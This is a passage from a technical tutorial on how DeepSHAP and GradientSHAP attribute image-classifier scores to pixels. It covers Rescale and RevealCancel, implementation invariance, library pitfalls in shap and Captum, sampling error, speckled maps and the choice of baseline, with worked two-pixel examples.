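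*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows where the error arises for other networks. Most units compute a weighted sum and then apply a ReLU. Rescale finds the correct Shapley value for the sum as a whole, then divides it among the inputs in proportion to what each added to the sum. The true Shapley value of each input also depends on its effect when other inputs are missing.

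In wiring B, for example, the outer ReLU receives 5 from the left pixel and −4 from the right. The total is positive, so Rescale passes both numbers back unchanged. But the right pixel lowers the score by 4 only if the left pixel is already present. Its Shapley value is −2, the average of its effects when added second (−4) and first (0), while Rescale uses only the case in which both pixels are present.

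Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, to deal with inputs that cancel each other. It splits the inputs to a ReLU into those that raise the sum and those that lower it, with totals Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. It then treats the two groups as two players and computes their Shapley values. If the sum is s′ on the baseline, the positive group gets

½ × [ReLU(s′ + Δ⁺) − ReLU(s′)] + ½ × [ReLU(s′ + Δ⁺ + Δ⁻) − ReLU(s′ + Δ⁻)]

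and the negative group gets the rest of Δy. Each group's share is then divided among its members in proportion, as in Rescale.

In the two-pixel network each group contains one pixel, so RevealCancel gives the exact answer, (3, −2), in both wirings. If a network computes min(x1, x2) from the first section as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), Rescale gives the smaller input all the credit, while RevealCancel gives each input half, as the Shapley value does. In a larger network each group has many members, and RevealCancel is an approximation too.

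Shrikumar and colleagues found that RevealCancel worked best on handwritten digits, but not on simulated DNA sequences. In the digit test, they used each method to choose which pixels to erase so that one digit would look like another to the network. Using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. On the DNA sequences, using RevealCancel in every layer produced noisier attributions than using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the rest. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that many of the convolutional units were receiving only noise and stayed at zero. Rescale assigns no attribution to the inputs of such a unit, but RevealCancel may assign some because it calculates the effect of the positive inputs without the negative ones.

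Most users never have to make this choice. Captum, a library for explaining networks written in the PyTorch framework, supports only Rescale. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which presents a package for the R language, describes both rules.

Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the error from Rescale on a function small enough to solve exactly, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 100), with inputs drawn at random between −1,000 and 1,000. A modified RevealCancel came much closer to the exact values than Rescale did, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel. Because the function is a single unit, the test does not show how errors build up over the dozens of layers in an image classifier.

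A larger background set does not solve the problem. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, classify DeepSHAP as a biased estimator because of the chain rule and the approximations within each layer. More background images reduce the random error in the average, but each baseline's attributions still contain error from Rescale, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. The (5, −4) in wiring B involves no sampling, so running the method again gives the same wrong answer.

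Less biased methods exist, but they need more computation. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe one called DASP, which passes probability distributions through the network instead of single activations. The number of runs it needs can grow with the square of the number of features. If each pixel is a feature, a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 features, and the square of that number is about 2.5 billion.

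The approximation can still be useful. In a 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues explained a classifier of handwritten zeros that combined a convolutional network with decision trees. They removed the 10% of pixels with the strongest positive or negative attributions and measured the change in the prediction. DeepSHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and about as well as IME, which samples random orders of the features, and it took roughly a tenth of the time or less. So DeepSHAP found pixels that mattered to that classifier, though attributions can rank pixels well even when their individual values are biased.

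### The same function with different attributions

Wirings A and B give the same score for every image, but DeepSHAP gives different answers for them, so it lacks implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection to DeepLIFT in 2017. Gradients are implementation invariant because the chain rule gives the same derivative whichever intermediate steps the network uses. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that ratios of finite differences, such as Δy/Δx, do not obey a chain rule in general.

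Their formula for this is not convincing by itself. The chain rule holds when a single number passes through one unit after another, because the intermediate differences cancel. It can fail when several inputs meet in one unit, because Rescale must divide that unit's difference among them, and the division depends on what earlier layers have done to each input. In wiring A, the outer ReLU receives 6, −4 and a constant of −1, whereas in wiring B the constant has already reduced the 6 to 5 before it reaches the outer ReLU.

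Their counterexample does settle the matter. It consists of two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The two-pixel network has the same design, with a weight of 3 on the left pixel. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Rescale gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, even though f and g always produce the same output.

Chen and colleagues, who developed DeepSHAP, acknowledge in the 2021 paper that it does not guarantee implementation invariance. They recommend it for debugging and for finding patterns to investigate further, particularly in large models. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest either models that people can interpret directly or methods that satisfy the axioms and are run long enough to be accurate.

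Merging two consecutive linear layers into one leaves the attributions unchanged, because linear multipliers combine exactly. But moving a constant from one side of a ReLU to the other, as in the two-pixel network, can change the attributions without changing any prediction. In that example, the attributions changed in size but not in sign. In a network with millions of units, there is no guarantee that the most highlighted region would stay the same.

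### Failures in the shap and Captum libraries

The SHAP library (Python package shap) offers DeepSHAP as DeepExplainer, and Captum offers it as DeepLiftShap. Both replace the gradient with a Rescale multiplier at each nonlinear step, so they have to detect every such step in the network. If they miss one, they use the ordinary gradient there, as though the step were linear, and completeness can fail without any visible sign in the heatmap.

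tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a package that analyses DNA models, gives an example. The network ended in a custom layer that multiplied each logit by its softmax probability, and the software did not know that this layer was nonlinear. For 20 baselines, the attributions missed the score difference they should have added up to by between 0.66 and 1.40. Once the user registered the multiplication as a nonlinear operation, the gap shrank to rounding error.

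Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* warns that the library supports only a small set of nonlinear layers. The 2026 code covers ReLU and several similar functions, max pooling and softmax. It also handles many operations that a network calls as plain functions, which earlier versions missed because they checked only layer objects. It still has no rule for SiLU, the activation function in EfficientNet, or for layer normalisation, which most vision transformers use in every block.

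Max pooling keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. Lundberg and Lee proposed a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for this operation, but Captum uses a different rule. With a baseline of zeros and the values 5, 4 and 0, the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0, while Captum's rule assigns the whole difference of 5 to the largest value. Captum's DeepSHAP maps can therefore differ from those of the published method in any network with max pooling, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

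In Captum, reusing a layer causes an error rather than a wrong map. Captum stores each layer's input and output during the forward pass and deletes them after using them in the backward pass. If the network uses the same ReLU object twice, the stored values are gone when Captum needs them again. The standard PyTorch code for ResNet-50 does this in every block. Giving each use its own ReLU object fixes the error without changing what the network computes.

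Softmax outputs produce maps that are hard to compare between images. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a sigmoid, which turns a single logit into a probability. If the logit is x1 + x2 and the baseline is (0, 0), the baseline probability is 0.5. For the input (50, 0), the probability is almost 1 and x1 gets an attribution of 0.5. For (100, 100), the probability is also almost 1, but x1 and x2 share the 0.5, so x1 gets only 0.25 even though it added twice as much to the logit as before.

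*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* recommends explaining the logit rather than the softmax probability. It also suggests subtracting each pixel's average attribution over all classes from its attribution for the class being explained, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A pixel that raises every logit equally then gets zero, leaving only the evidence that favours one class over the others.

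DeepExplainer checks by default that its attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the average background score. Users can switch this check off, but a failure is a reason to look for a layer that the software has mishandled. Captum reports the gap between the two totals only on request, and a large gap doesn't always mean the attributions are wrong. In the tangermeme tutorial, the gap ranged from about −2.3 to −3.8 for correct attributions because Captum had applied the user's own adjustment for DNA data before calculating it. Without that adjustment, the gap was close to zero.

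Passing the check shows only that the total is right. Wiring B's values, (5, −4), add up to 1 and pass, though each is 2 away from its Shapley value.

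## How GradientSHAP averages gradients between reference images and the input

GradientSHAP picks a random baseline and a random point on the straight line between that baseline and the image. It computes the gradient of the class score at that point, multiplies it by the difference between the image and the baseline, and averages the results over many draws. Unlike DeepSHAP, it uses only ordinary gradients, so it needs no special rules for the layers inside the network. It builds on integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the whole line from a single baseline.

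### Saturation and integrated gradients

A function saturates when further changes to its input no longer affect its output. The gradient is then close to zero, even if the input raised the output a lot before that point. The one-input network from the first section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), saturates at x = 1. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) note in *Saliency Strikes Back* that gradients often vanish when a classifier's score is near its maximum. This matters because people often want to explain confident predictions.

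A nonzero gradient can also mislead. In the two-pixel network, the gradient at the image (2, 4) is 3 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. Multiplying each value by its pixel's brightness gives (6, −4), which adds up to 2, although the class score is only 1. The gradient at the image does not reflect that the score stays at zero for darker copies of the image.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore average the gradient over the whole line from the baseline x′ to the image x:

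IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the points in between are darkened copies of the image. Take the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Its gradient is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2, so the average gradient is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the function's output.

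Completeness follows from the chain rule. Write h(α) for the score at position α on the line. Its slope is

h′(α) = Σ (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∂f/∂x(i)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. The argument requires f to be continuous and to have a gradient at almost every point of the line, which is normally true of networks made of ReLUs and pooling.

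The same argument works for any path from baseline to image, so completeness is no reason to prefer a straight one. For example, the two orders used to compute the two-pixel network's Shapley values are also paths, and their attributions, (5, −4) and (1, 0), both add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line for its symmetry. They prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two features that play the same role in the function and have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline.

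### From one baseline to many

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, extended the method to a whole background set and called the result expected gradients:

EG(i) = E[ (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∂f/∂x(i) ], with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

E stands for the average over baselines x′ from the background set and over positions α between 0 and 1. Computing a full integral for every baseline would be slow, so GradientSHAP estimates both averages together, using one random baseline and one random α per draw. The exact attributions sum to the image's score minus the average score of the baselines, as in DeepSHAP.

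Erion and colleagues designed this shortcut for training networks, not for explaining single images. During training, they penalized unwanted attributions, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. One draw per image at each step was enough, because the errors averaged out over many steps. When explaining a single prediction, there are no later steps to average over, so all the draws have to be taken at once. They took 100 for the maps in their figures.

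They also compared expected gradients with integrated gradients and plain gradients on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data. Expected gradients performed best on 17, usually by a small margin. On one benchmark it scored 3.73, against 3.67 for integrated gradients and 0.10 for plain gradients. Nearly all of that improvement came from switching from plain to integrated gradients, and very little from using more than one baseline.

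### The two-pixel network, exactly and by sampling

With a black baseline, the points on the line to (2, 4) are (2α, 4α), and the class score there is ReLU(6α − 4α − 1) = ReLU(2α − 1). The score and its gradient are zero on the first half of the line, and the gradient is (3, −1) on the second half. The left pixel therefore gets an attribution of 2 × 3 × 1/2 = 3, and the right pixel gets 4 × (−1) × 1/2 = −2.

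Integrated gradients gives (3, −2) for both wirings because it uses only the gradient of the whole function. DeepSHAP gave these values in wiring A but not in wiring B. The two methods match in wiring A because, when a ReLU receives a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the average slope that the Rescale rule uses equals the average gradient along the line.

GradientSHAP gives (3, −2) only on average. A draw from the second half of the line gives (6, −4) and a draw from the first half gives (0, 0), each with probability 1/2. The left pixel's value therefore has a standard deviation of 3, and the average of n draws has a standard error of 3/√n, which is about 1.3 with 5 draws and 0.2 with 200.

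With 5 draws, the left pixel can only get 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 or 6, so the correct value of 3 is impossible. One run in 32 gives a blank map. In this example, the two pixels keep their correct ratio in every map that isn't blank, so rescaling the colours would hide the error. In a real network, the gradients of different pixels change at different points on the line, so sampling error can change which region is highlighted most strongly.

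Using several baselines adds more randomness. The background set from the previous section contains the black image and (2, 0). On the line from (2, 0) to (2, 4), the gradient is (3, −1) throughout, but the left pixel doesn't change, so every draw gives (0, −4). Averaging over both baselines gives (1.5, −3), as DeepSHAP did for wiring A. But only a quarter of all draws now give the left pixel a nonzero attribution. With 5 draws, there is a 24% chance that the left pixel, the only one that supports the class, gets exactly zero.

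### One name, two sets of defaults

The two main libraries use different default sample counts. Captum's GradientShap takes 5 draws per image, while the SHAP library, which calls the method GradientExplainer, takes 200. All else being equal, Captum's default map has about six times the sampling error. Five draws also use at most five baselines, however large the background set is.

Captum can also add random noise to the image before each draw. Its documentation describes the noise as part of the method, but the default noise level is zero. GradientExplainer has a similar option, local smoothing, which is also off by default. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* recommends it for smoother maps, though that example explains the score in terms of an early convolutional layer rather than the pixels.

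Noise can change the attributions a lot. Captum's introductory example applies two methods to a tiny network with three inputs:

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | −0.59 | −1.55 | −1.01 |
| GradientSHAP, 4 draws, noise of 0.09 | −0.15 | −1.62 | −1.58 |

Most of the difference comes from the noise that GradientSHAP adds to the input. One hidden unit receives about −0.04 from the original input and stays off, but the noise often switches it on, and the first input value then no longer affects the score. The GradientSHAP values therefore describe the network's behaviour around the input, where this unit is sometimes on, more than its behaviour at the input. The baselines explain little of the difference because they were also almost zero. The random positions on the line between baseline and input explain little of it either, because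 the hidden layer has no bias terms and the network's gradient therefore hardly changes between zero and the input.

A paper that reports only "GradientSHAP" therefore leaves out much of what a reader needs to reproduce its maps: the library, the background set, the number of draws, the noise level and the layer.

### Aumann–Shapley values, not Shapley values

For a single baseline, GradientSHAP converges to Aumann–Shapley values, which come from a method economists use to share costs when people can demand any amount of something. Despite its name, GradientSHAP does not converge to Shapley values.

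Sundararajan and Najmi explain how Shapley values and integrated gradients are related. Computing a Shapley value involves switching each feature from its baseline value to its image value in one jump. If we instead divide each feature's change into many small steps, treat each step as a separate player, and put all the steps in random order, the features advance more or less together. The path therefore stays close to the straight line from the baseline to the image. If the function is smooth, the sum of the Shapley values for each feature's steps approaches that feature's integrated gradients value as the steps shrink.

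For the function min(x1, x2) from the first section, with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (0, 1), but the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

More draws cannot close this gap, because x2 is the smaller number all along the line and every draw gives (0, 1). The SHAP documentation says that averaging over baselines adapts integrated gradients to approximate SHAP values. But averaging changes only what replaces a missing feature, and the path from each baseline is still a straight line. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* adds the conditions that the features are independent and that the explanation model is linear between the input and the baselines. If the classifier is also linear there, its gradient is constant, and GradientSHAP and SHAP values agree.

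The gap between integrated gradients and Shapley values can be small for other functions. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of (x1 + x2)³ with a zero baseline and the input (5, 1), where integrated gradients gives (180, 36) and the Shapley values are (170, 46). In the two-pixel network, the two methods agree for the image (2, 4), but for the slightly darker image (2, 3), integrated gradients gives (4, −2) and the Shapley values are (3.5, −1.5).

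*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) compared GradientSHAP with Kernel SHAP, which does estimate Shapley values, on a system that recommends settings for an industrial process. The two methods' results correlated above 0.99. This agreement may not carry over to an image classifier, which has far more inputs and many more places where its gradient jumps.

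### Why the maps look speckled

Pixel-level maps from GradientSHAP often look like scattered dots, partly because too few samples are drawn. But integrated gradients, which involves no random draws, also produces speckled maps. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) found noisy maps on two ImageNet classifiers in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. They attribute the noise to shattered gradients, meaning that the gradient in deep networks fluctuates so sharply from one input to the next that it resembles white noise.

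Averaging over baselines helped only a little. On one of the classifiers, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ fell from 1.62 with one random-noise baseline to 1.52 with five. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes averaging along the path as only a partial fix.

Some of the speckle comes from the way networks shrink their grids. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of an image of 16 by 16 pixels, all of brightness 1. A 2 by 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across it two pixels at a time, so each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is then −1 for one pixel in every block of four and 1 for the others, which makes a regular pattern of dots.

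Max pooling has a similar effect, because the gradient flows back only to the largest value in each window and the rest get zero. Muzellec and colleagues measured how much fine detail the gradients of a ResNet50 contain and found that it jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the network can't have learned it from pictures. Replacing max pooling with average pooling clearly reduced the trend.

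Researchers have long disagreed about whether the speckle means anything. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists the view that noisy maps faithfully describe what the network does, along with explanations that attribute the noise to saturation or to meaningless local jumps in the gradient. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open.

Muzellec and colleagues' results suggest that much of the speckle is uninformative. After they removed the fine detail from the gradient, what was left predicted how the score would respond to small changes in the image almost as well as the full gradient did. The speckle still correctly shows how changing a single pixel would affect the score, but it is a poor guide to which parts of the image the network uses.

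A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. The noise options in Captum and SHAP do much the same. Goh and colleagues warn that too little noise leaves the speckle and too much makes the map irrelevant. Sarpong and Commey describe SmoothGrad as estimating the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so the cleaner map explains a slightly different function from the original model.

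In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) give less weight to gradients near the baseline instead of adding noise. They prove that this cuts the variance of the attributions to a third if the gradient's fluctuations behave like white noise. But the weighting also shrinks the attributions. For a linear function, it halves them while reducing the standard deviation of the noise only to 58% of its former size, so the noise grows relative to the attributions. The method also does not satisfy ordinary completeness.

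### How many samples, and how to check them

With a single baseline, there is little reason to sample at random, because evenly spaced points on the line estimate the same integral with less error. Kamalov and colleagues note that for smooth models this error shrinks in proportion to 1/m for m points, while random sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. In the two-pixel network, evenly spaced points ending at the image give an attribution for the left pixel that is off by at most 3/m. With 5 points, that is 0.6, compared with a standard error of 1.3 for 5 random draws.

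Random draws make sense when the background set is large. With 100 reference images, sampling 50 points on the line from each one to the input would take 5,000 gradients, while 200 random draws give a rough estimate with only 200.

For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%, although their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Later language models can need just as many. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 points for three models and 1,000 for a fourth. The number needed depends on how often the gradient changes along the line, so a setting that works for one network may not work for another.

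The usual check is completeness, which compares the sum of the attributions with the difference in scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for integrated gradients, the gap between the two equals the numerical error in the sum. As with DeepSHAP, the sum can be right even when the attributions for individual pixels are wrong.

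*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) shows that the total can be accurate with far fewer steps than it takes to identify the top contributors reliably. It used integration with a black baseline to score 16,384 routes through a network, rather than pixels, on 1,012 images. The total was within 1% at 8 steps, the smallest number used. But it took 64 steps for the list of top routes to overlap by more than 90% with the 512-step list on the vast majority of images.

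A better check therefore also tests whether the map has stopped changing. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, reports the completeness gap together with the correlation between the maps from m steps and from 2m steps. GradientSHAP can be checked in a similar way, by running it twice with different random seeds and doubling the number of draws if the hottest regions move. SHAP's 200 draws are a reasonable start, but Captum's 5 are enough only for a quick test that the code runs. In the two-pixel network, reducing the left pixel's standard error to a tenth of its value takes 100 draws, and reducing it to a hundredth takes 10,000.

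Captum's convergence delta is harder to interpret with GradientSHAP because it reports a separate gap for each draw between the summed attributions and the true difference in output. A single draw can be far off even when nothing is wrong. In the two-pixel network, the attributions from each draw sum to either 2 or 0 while the true difference is 1, so every gap is either +1 or −1. Only the average of these signed gaps shrinks as the number of draws increases.

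Small gaps can also mislead if the user has added noise, because Captum compares each draw with the score of the noisy copy, not the original image. In Captum's three-input example, none of the four gaps for the input in the table exceeds 0.01, but the GradientSHAP attributions add up to −3.36, while the score difference for the original input is −3.15.

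## How the choice of baseline changes the map

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP explain why the classifier's score for an image differs from its score for a baseline. Changing the baseline changes the difference being explained, so the map can look very different even when the classifier and the image stay the same.

GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP's Rescale rule both multiply by a pixel's distance from its baseline value, so a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline gets exactly zero, however strongly the network relies on it. Exact Shapley values have this property too, because swapping a pixel for an identical one never changes the score.

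Pixels that match the baseline get zero credit, which is misleading when their colour is itself evidence. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 to tell melanoma from two harmless kinds of skin lesion. Black is strongly associated with melanoma in these photographs, but a dark melanoma differs so little from a black baseline that it gets almost no credit. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore used random noise as the baseline instead of black.

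Ordinary photographs have the same problem. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a map of a killer whale that leaves out the black parts of the animal. In other kinds of data, zero can be a dangerous value. In their example, a patient's blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but a baseline of zero gives that measurement no importance.

A zero attribution is sometimes useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone refused a loan would want to know about things they can change, such as a missing diploma, rather than their age. Setting the baseline's age to the applicant's own age gives age an attribution of zero, which removes it from the explanation.

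### Four baselines for the two-pixel network

For the image (2, 4), wiring A gives a class score of 1. These are its attributions with four choices of baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Left pixel | Right pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 5 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Both of these, averaged | 2.5 | 1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Bright, (5, 5) | 9 | −9 | 1 | −8 |

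Each sum equals 1 minus the baseline's score, so every row satisfies completeness. DeepSHAP gives these values, and GradientSHAP approaches them with enough draws.

The bright baseline reverses the signs of both attributions. On the line from (5, 5) to (2, 4), the gradient is (3, −1) throughout. The left pixel is 3 units darker in the image than in the baseline, which lowers the score by 9. The right pixel is 1 unit darker, which raises the score by 1. The network itself is unchanged, so a brighter left pixel still raises the score and a brighter right pixel still lowers it. The sign of an attribution shows whether moving from the baseline's value to the image's value raised the score, which is easy to confuse with whether the pixel supports the class.

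The baseline also affects how much the wiring matters. With the baselines (2, 0) and (5, 5), DeepSHAP gives the same attributions in wirings A and B, because the network behaves linearly between those baselines and the image. The attributions differ only when the black image is used as a baseline, since some ReLUs are off there. DeepSHAP's lack of implementation invariance can therefore go unnoticed if only one baseline is tested.

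### Black, white, grey, blurred and random images

Black remains the usual baseline. In November 2026, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* used it for all its path-based methods and called this standard practice. A black baseline assumes that darkness means absence, which is reasonable for a bright object on a dark background. But it gives little attribution to dark pixels, even when they matter to the classifier. A white baseline has the same problem with bright pixels, and any other constant colour has it with pixels close to that colour.

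A black baseline has a second weakness. Sarpong and Commey point out that the line from a black image to the input starts far from anything in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture of a flat-coated retriever, for which the class probability spikes along the line. The map includes the gradients from these parts of the line too.

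An array of zeros may not be a black image. Many networks expect images with the average colour of the training set already subtracted, so a baseline of zeros is a uniform image in that average colour. For ImageNet, the large photograph collection used to train many classifiers, this colour is grey.

Using the mean image as the baseline assumes that the average is neutral. Sarpong and Commey note that the mean image is statistically close to the data but can still look unlike any real picture. Grey objects disappear against a grey baseline, just as black objects do against a black one. If one class dominates the data, the mean also leans towards that class.

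Sturmfels and colleagues tried to remove the blind spot by giving each pixel the permitted value farthest from its own. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value, but the baseline becomes a sort of negative of the image. It contains a lot of information about the image, so it no longer represents absence.

A blurred copy of the image is a more intuitive stand-in for missing information. Using it as the baseline means assuming that the evidence is in the fine detail, so the attributions favour pixels that differ from their neighbours. A large, evenly coloured object may get credit only along its edges. Blurring can also raise the class score. Fully blurring the two-pixel image (2, 4) gives (3, 3), which scores 5. In wiring A, the attributions are then (−3, −1). Both pixels count against the class because the image scores lower than its blurred copy.

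A random-noise baseline doesn't consistently hide pixels of one particular colour, but any single noise image will match some of the real pixels by chance and leave gaps in the map. Averaging over many noise images fills the gaps. Noise drawn independently for each pixel also lacks the similarity between neighbouring pixels that photographs usually have, and the network has probably never seen anything like it.

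Another version uses the image itself, with noise added, as the baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues show that averaging over such baselines is close to SmoothGrad. With little noise, the baseline still contains most of the picture, so the map shows how the score responds to small disturbances more than how much the whole object contributes.

### Other images as baselines

Using training images as baselines avoids several of these problems. The map then shows which regions make this image score higher or lower than a typical one, and no single colour is left out of every comparison. However, the blends between two photographs look like double exposures, which are no more realistic than a darkened copy. Sturmfels and colleagues also found that the total attribution needs more samples to converge than with a single baseline.

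When training images serve as baselines, some will belong to the class being explained. A polyp accounts for little of the score when the baseline also shows a polyp. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifiers of large microscope slides, therefore takes its baselines from the opposite class. For a slide with a tumour, it uses patches from slides without one. *FRInGe* (2026) cites similar work in particle physics, where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero.

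This works best when there is an obvious alternative, such as healthy tissue, but a classifier with 1,000 classes has 999 possible comparisons for each image. A map explaining "why a wolf and not a husky" may highlight different pixels from one explaining "why a wolf and not a bus", so anyone publishing such a map needs to name the comparison class.

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, generate a healthy version of the same scan to use as the baseline. They argue that a medical baseline should have a near-neutral score for the disease, look like a plausible scan, and be close to the original. A scan from a random healthy patient meets the first two conditions but shows different anatomy, so some of the attribution can fall on differences unrelated to the disease.

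One example is manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus. Disease can appear as missing pressure, which the recording shows as low values. A baseline of zeros is close to those values, so it suppresses the attribution of the diseased region. A generated healthy recording used as the baseline has normal pressure in that region, so it differs greatly from the patient's recording there.

### Baselines with a neutral score

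One can also choose a baseline by how the network responds to it, rather than by how it looks. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, object that several inputs may qualify. Their example is the function x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3.

The example is weaker than it looks because completeness gives its only input the whole difference in output, which is the same for all three baselines. But the objection holds with two inputs, as the next baseline shows.

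*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) defines a neutral baseline as one on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. Among the boundary points within the range of the training data, it recommends the one closest to the input, because a longer line from baseline to input may cross the boundary again and mix gradients from several parts of it.

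To find candidate baselines in a two-class problem, the algorithm starts from an example and computes its predicted probability. It moves the example towards a random training example of the class with the lower predicted probability, taking bigger steps when the probability is farther from 0.5. It repeats this until the probability is 0.5. The user then picks the candidate nearest to the input.

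Suppose the two-pixel network predicts its class whenever the score is above zero. The boundary point nearest to (2, 4) is (1.7, 4.1), where 3 × 1.7 − 4.1 − 1 = 0. Using this point as the baseline gives attributions of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the left pixel and −0.1 × −1 = 0.1 for the right. The black image also scores zero but gives (3, −2), so baselines with the same neutral score can produce different maps.

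Morasso and colleagues got only positive attributions with their preferred baseline, and both signs with a badly placed one. The absence of negative attributions, which they treat as an advantage, follows from the geometry. The score falls fastest toward the nearest boundary point, so each pixel's difference from that baseline has the same sign as its gradient, and their product cannot be negative. In the example, the right pixel gets a positive attribution even though brightening it lowers the score. Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the gradients and differences separately, which recovers the direction of each effect.

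The tests of the guidelines used only integrated gradients and synthetic data. The most image-like test used 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. Photographs are harder, because the nearest point on the classifier's decision boundary is often a copy of the image with noise too faint to see. Requiring the baseline to resemble the training data should rule out such copies, but that resemblance is difficult to check for a photograph.

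*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the neutral-score rule. It argues from object detection, where one output is the position of a box around the object, and there is no reason for a black image to produce a position of zero. The paper concludes that any image can serve as the baseline, depending on the user's needs, though it considers black the closest to how people and models perceive images. Completeness holds for any baseline, so any choice is mathematically valid, but the preference for black is harder to defend when the features to be explained are dark lesions.

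### What the comparisons found

In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the Inception V4 network had classified correctly. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how quickly the network's score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that the replacement value can favour a matching baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines this problem in detail.

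When Sturmfels and colleagues instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random. The object is often in the middle of the picture, so even a random map has its centre in roughly the right place. They did not name a best baseline.

Liu and colleagues later tested baselines that keep random blocks of the image and replace the rest, to imitate the partly filled images that Shapley values require. They thought the resulting maps looked better, but on 500 ImageNet pictures, removing the highest-ranked pixels had almost the same effect as it did with zero and mean baselines.

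Geiger and colleagues compared baselines on three kinds of medical image, using integrated gradients for single baselines and expected gradients for sets. The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased, so lower is better:

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
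| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mean of healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 50 healthy images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Generated healthy version | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The last row uses a baseline generated by a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while guiding the result towards a healthy scan. The diffusion model doesn't use the classifier, so the classifier can't have influenced the baseline. A second generator, which did use the classifier, gave 0.72, 0.88 and 0.61.

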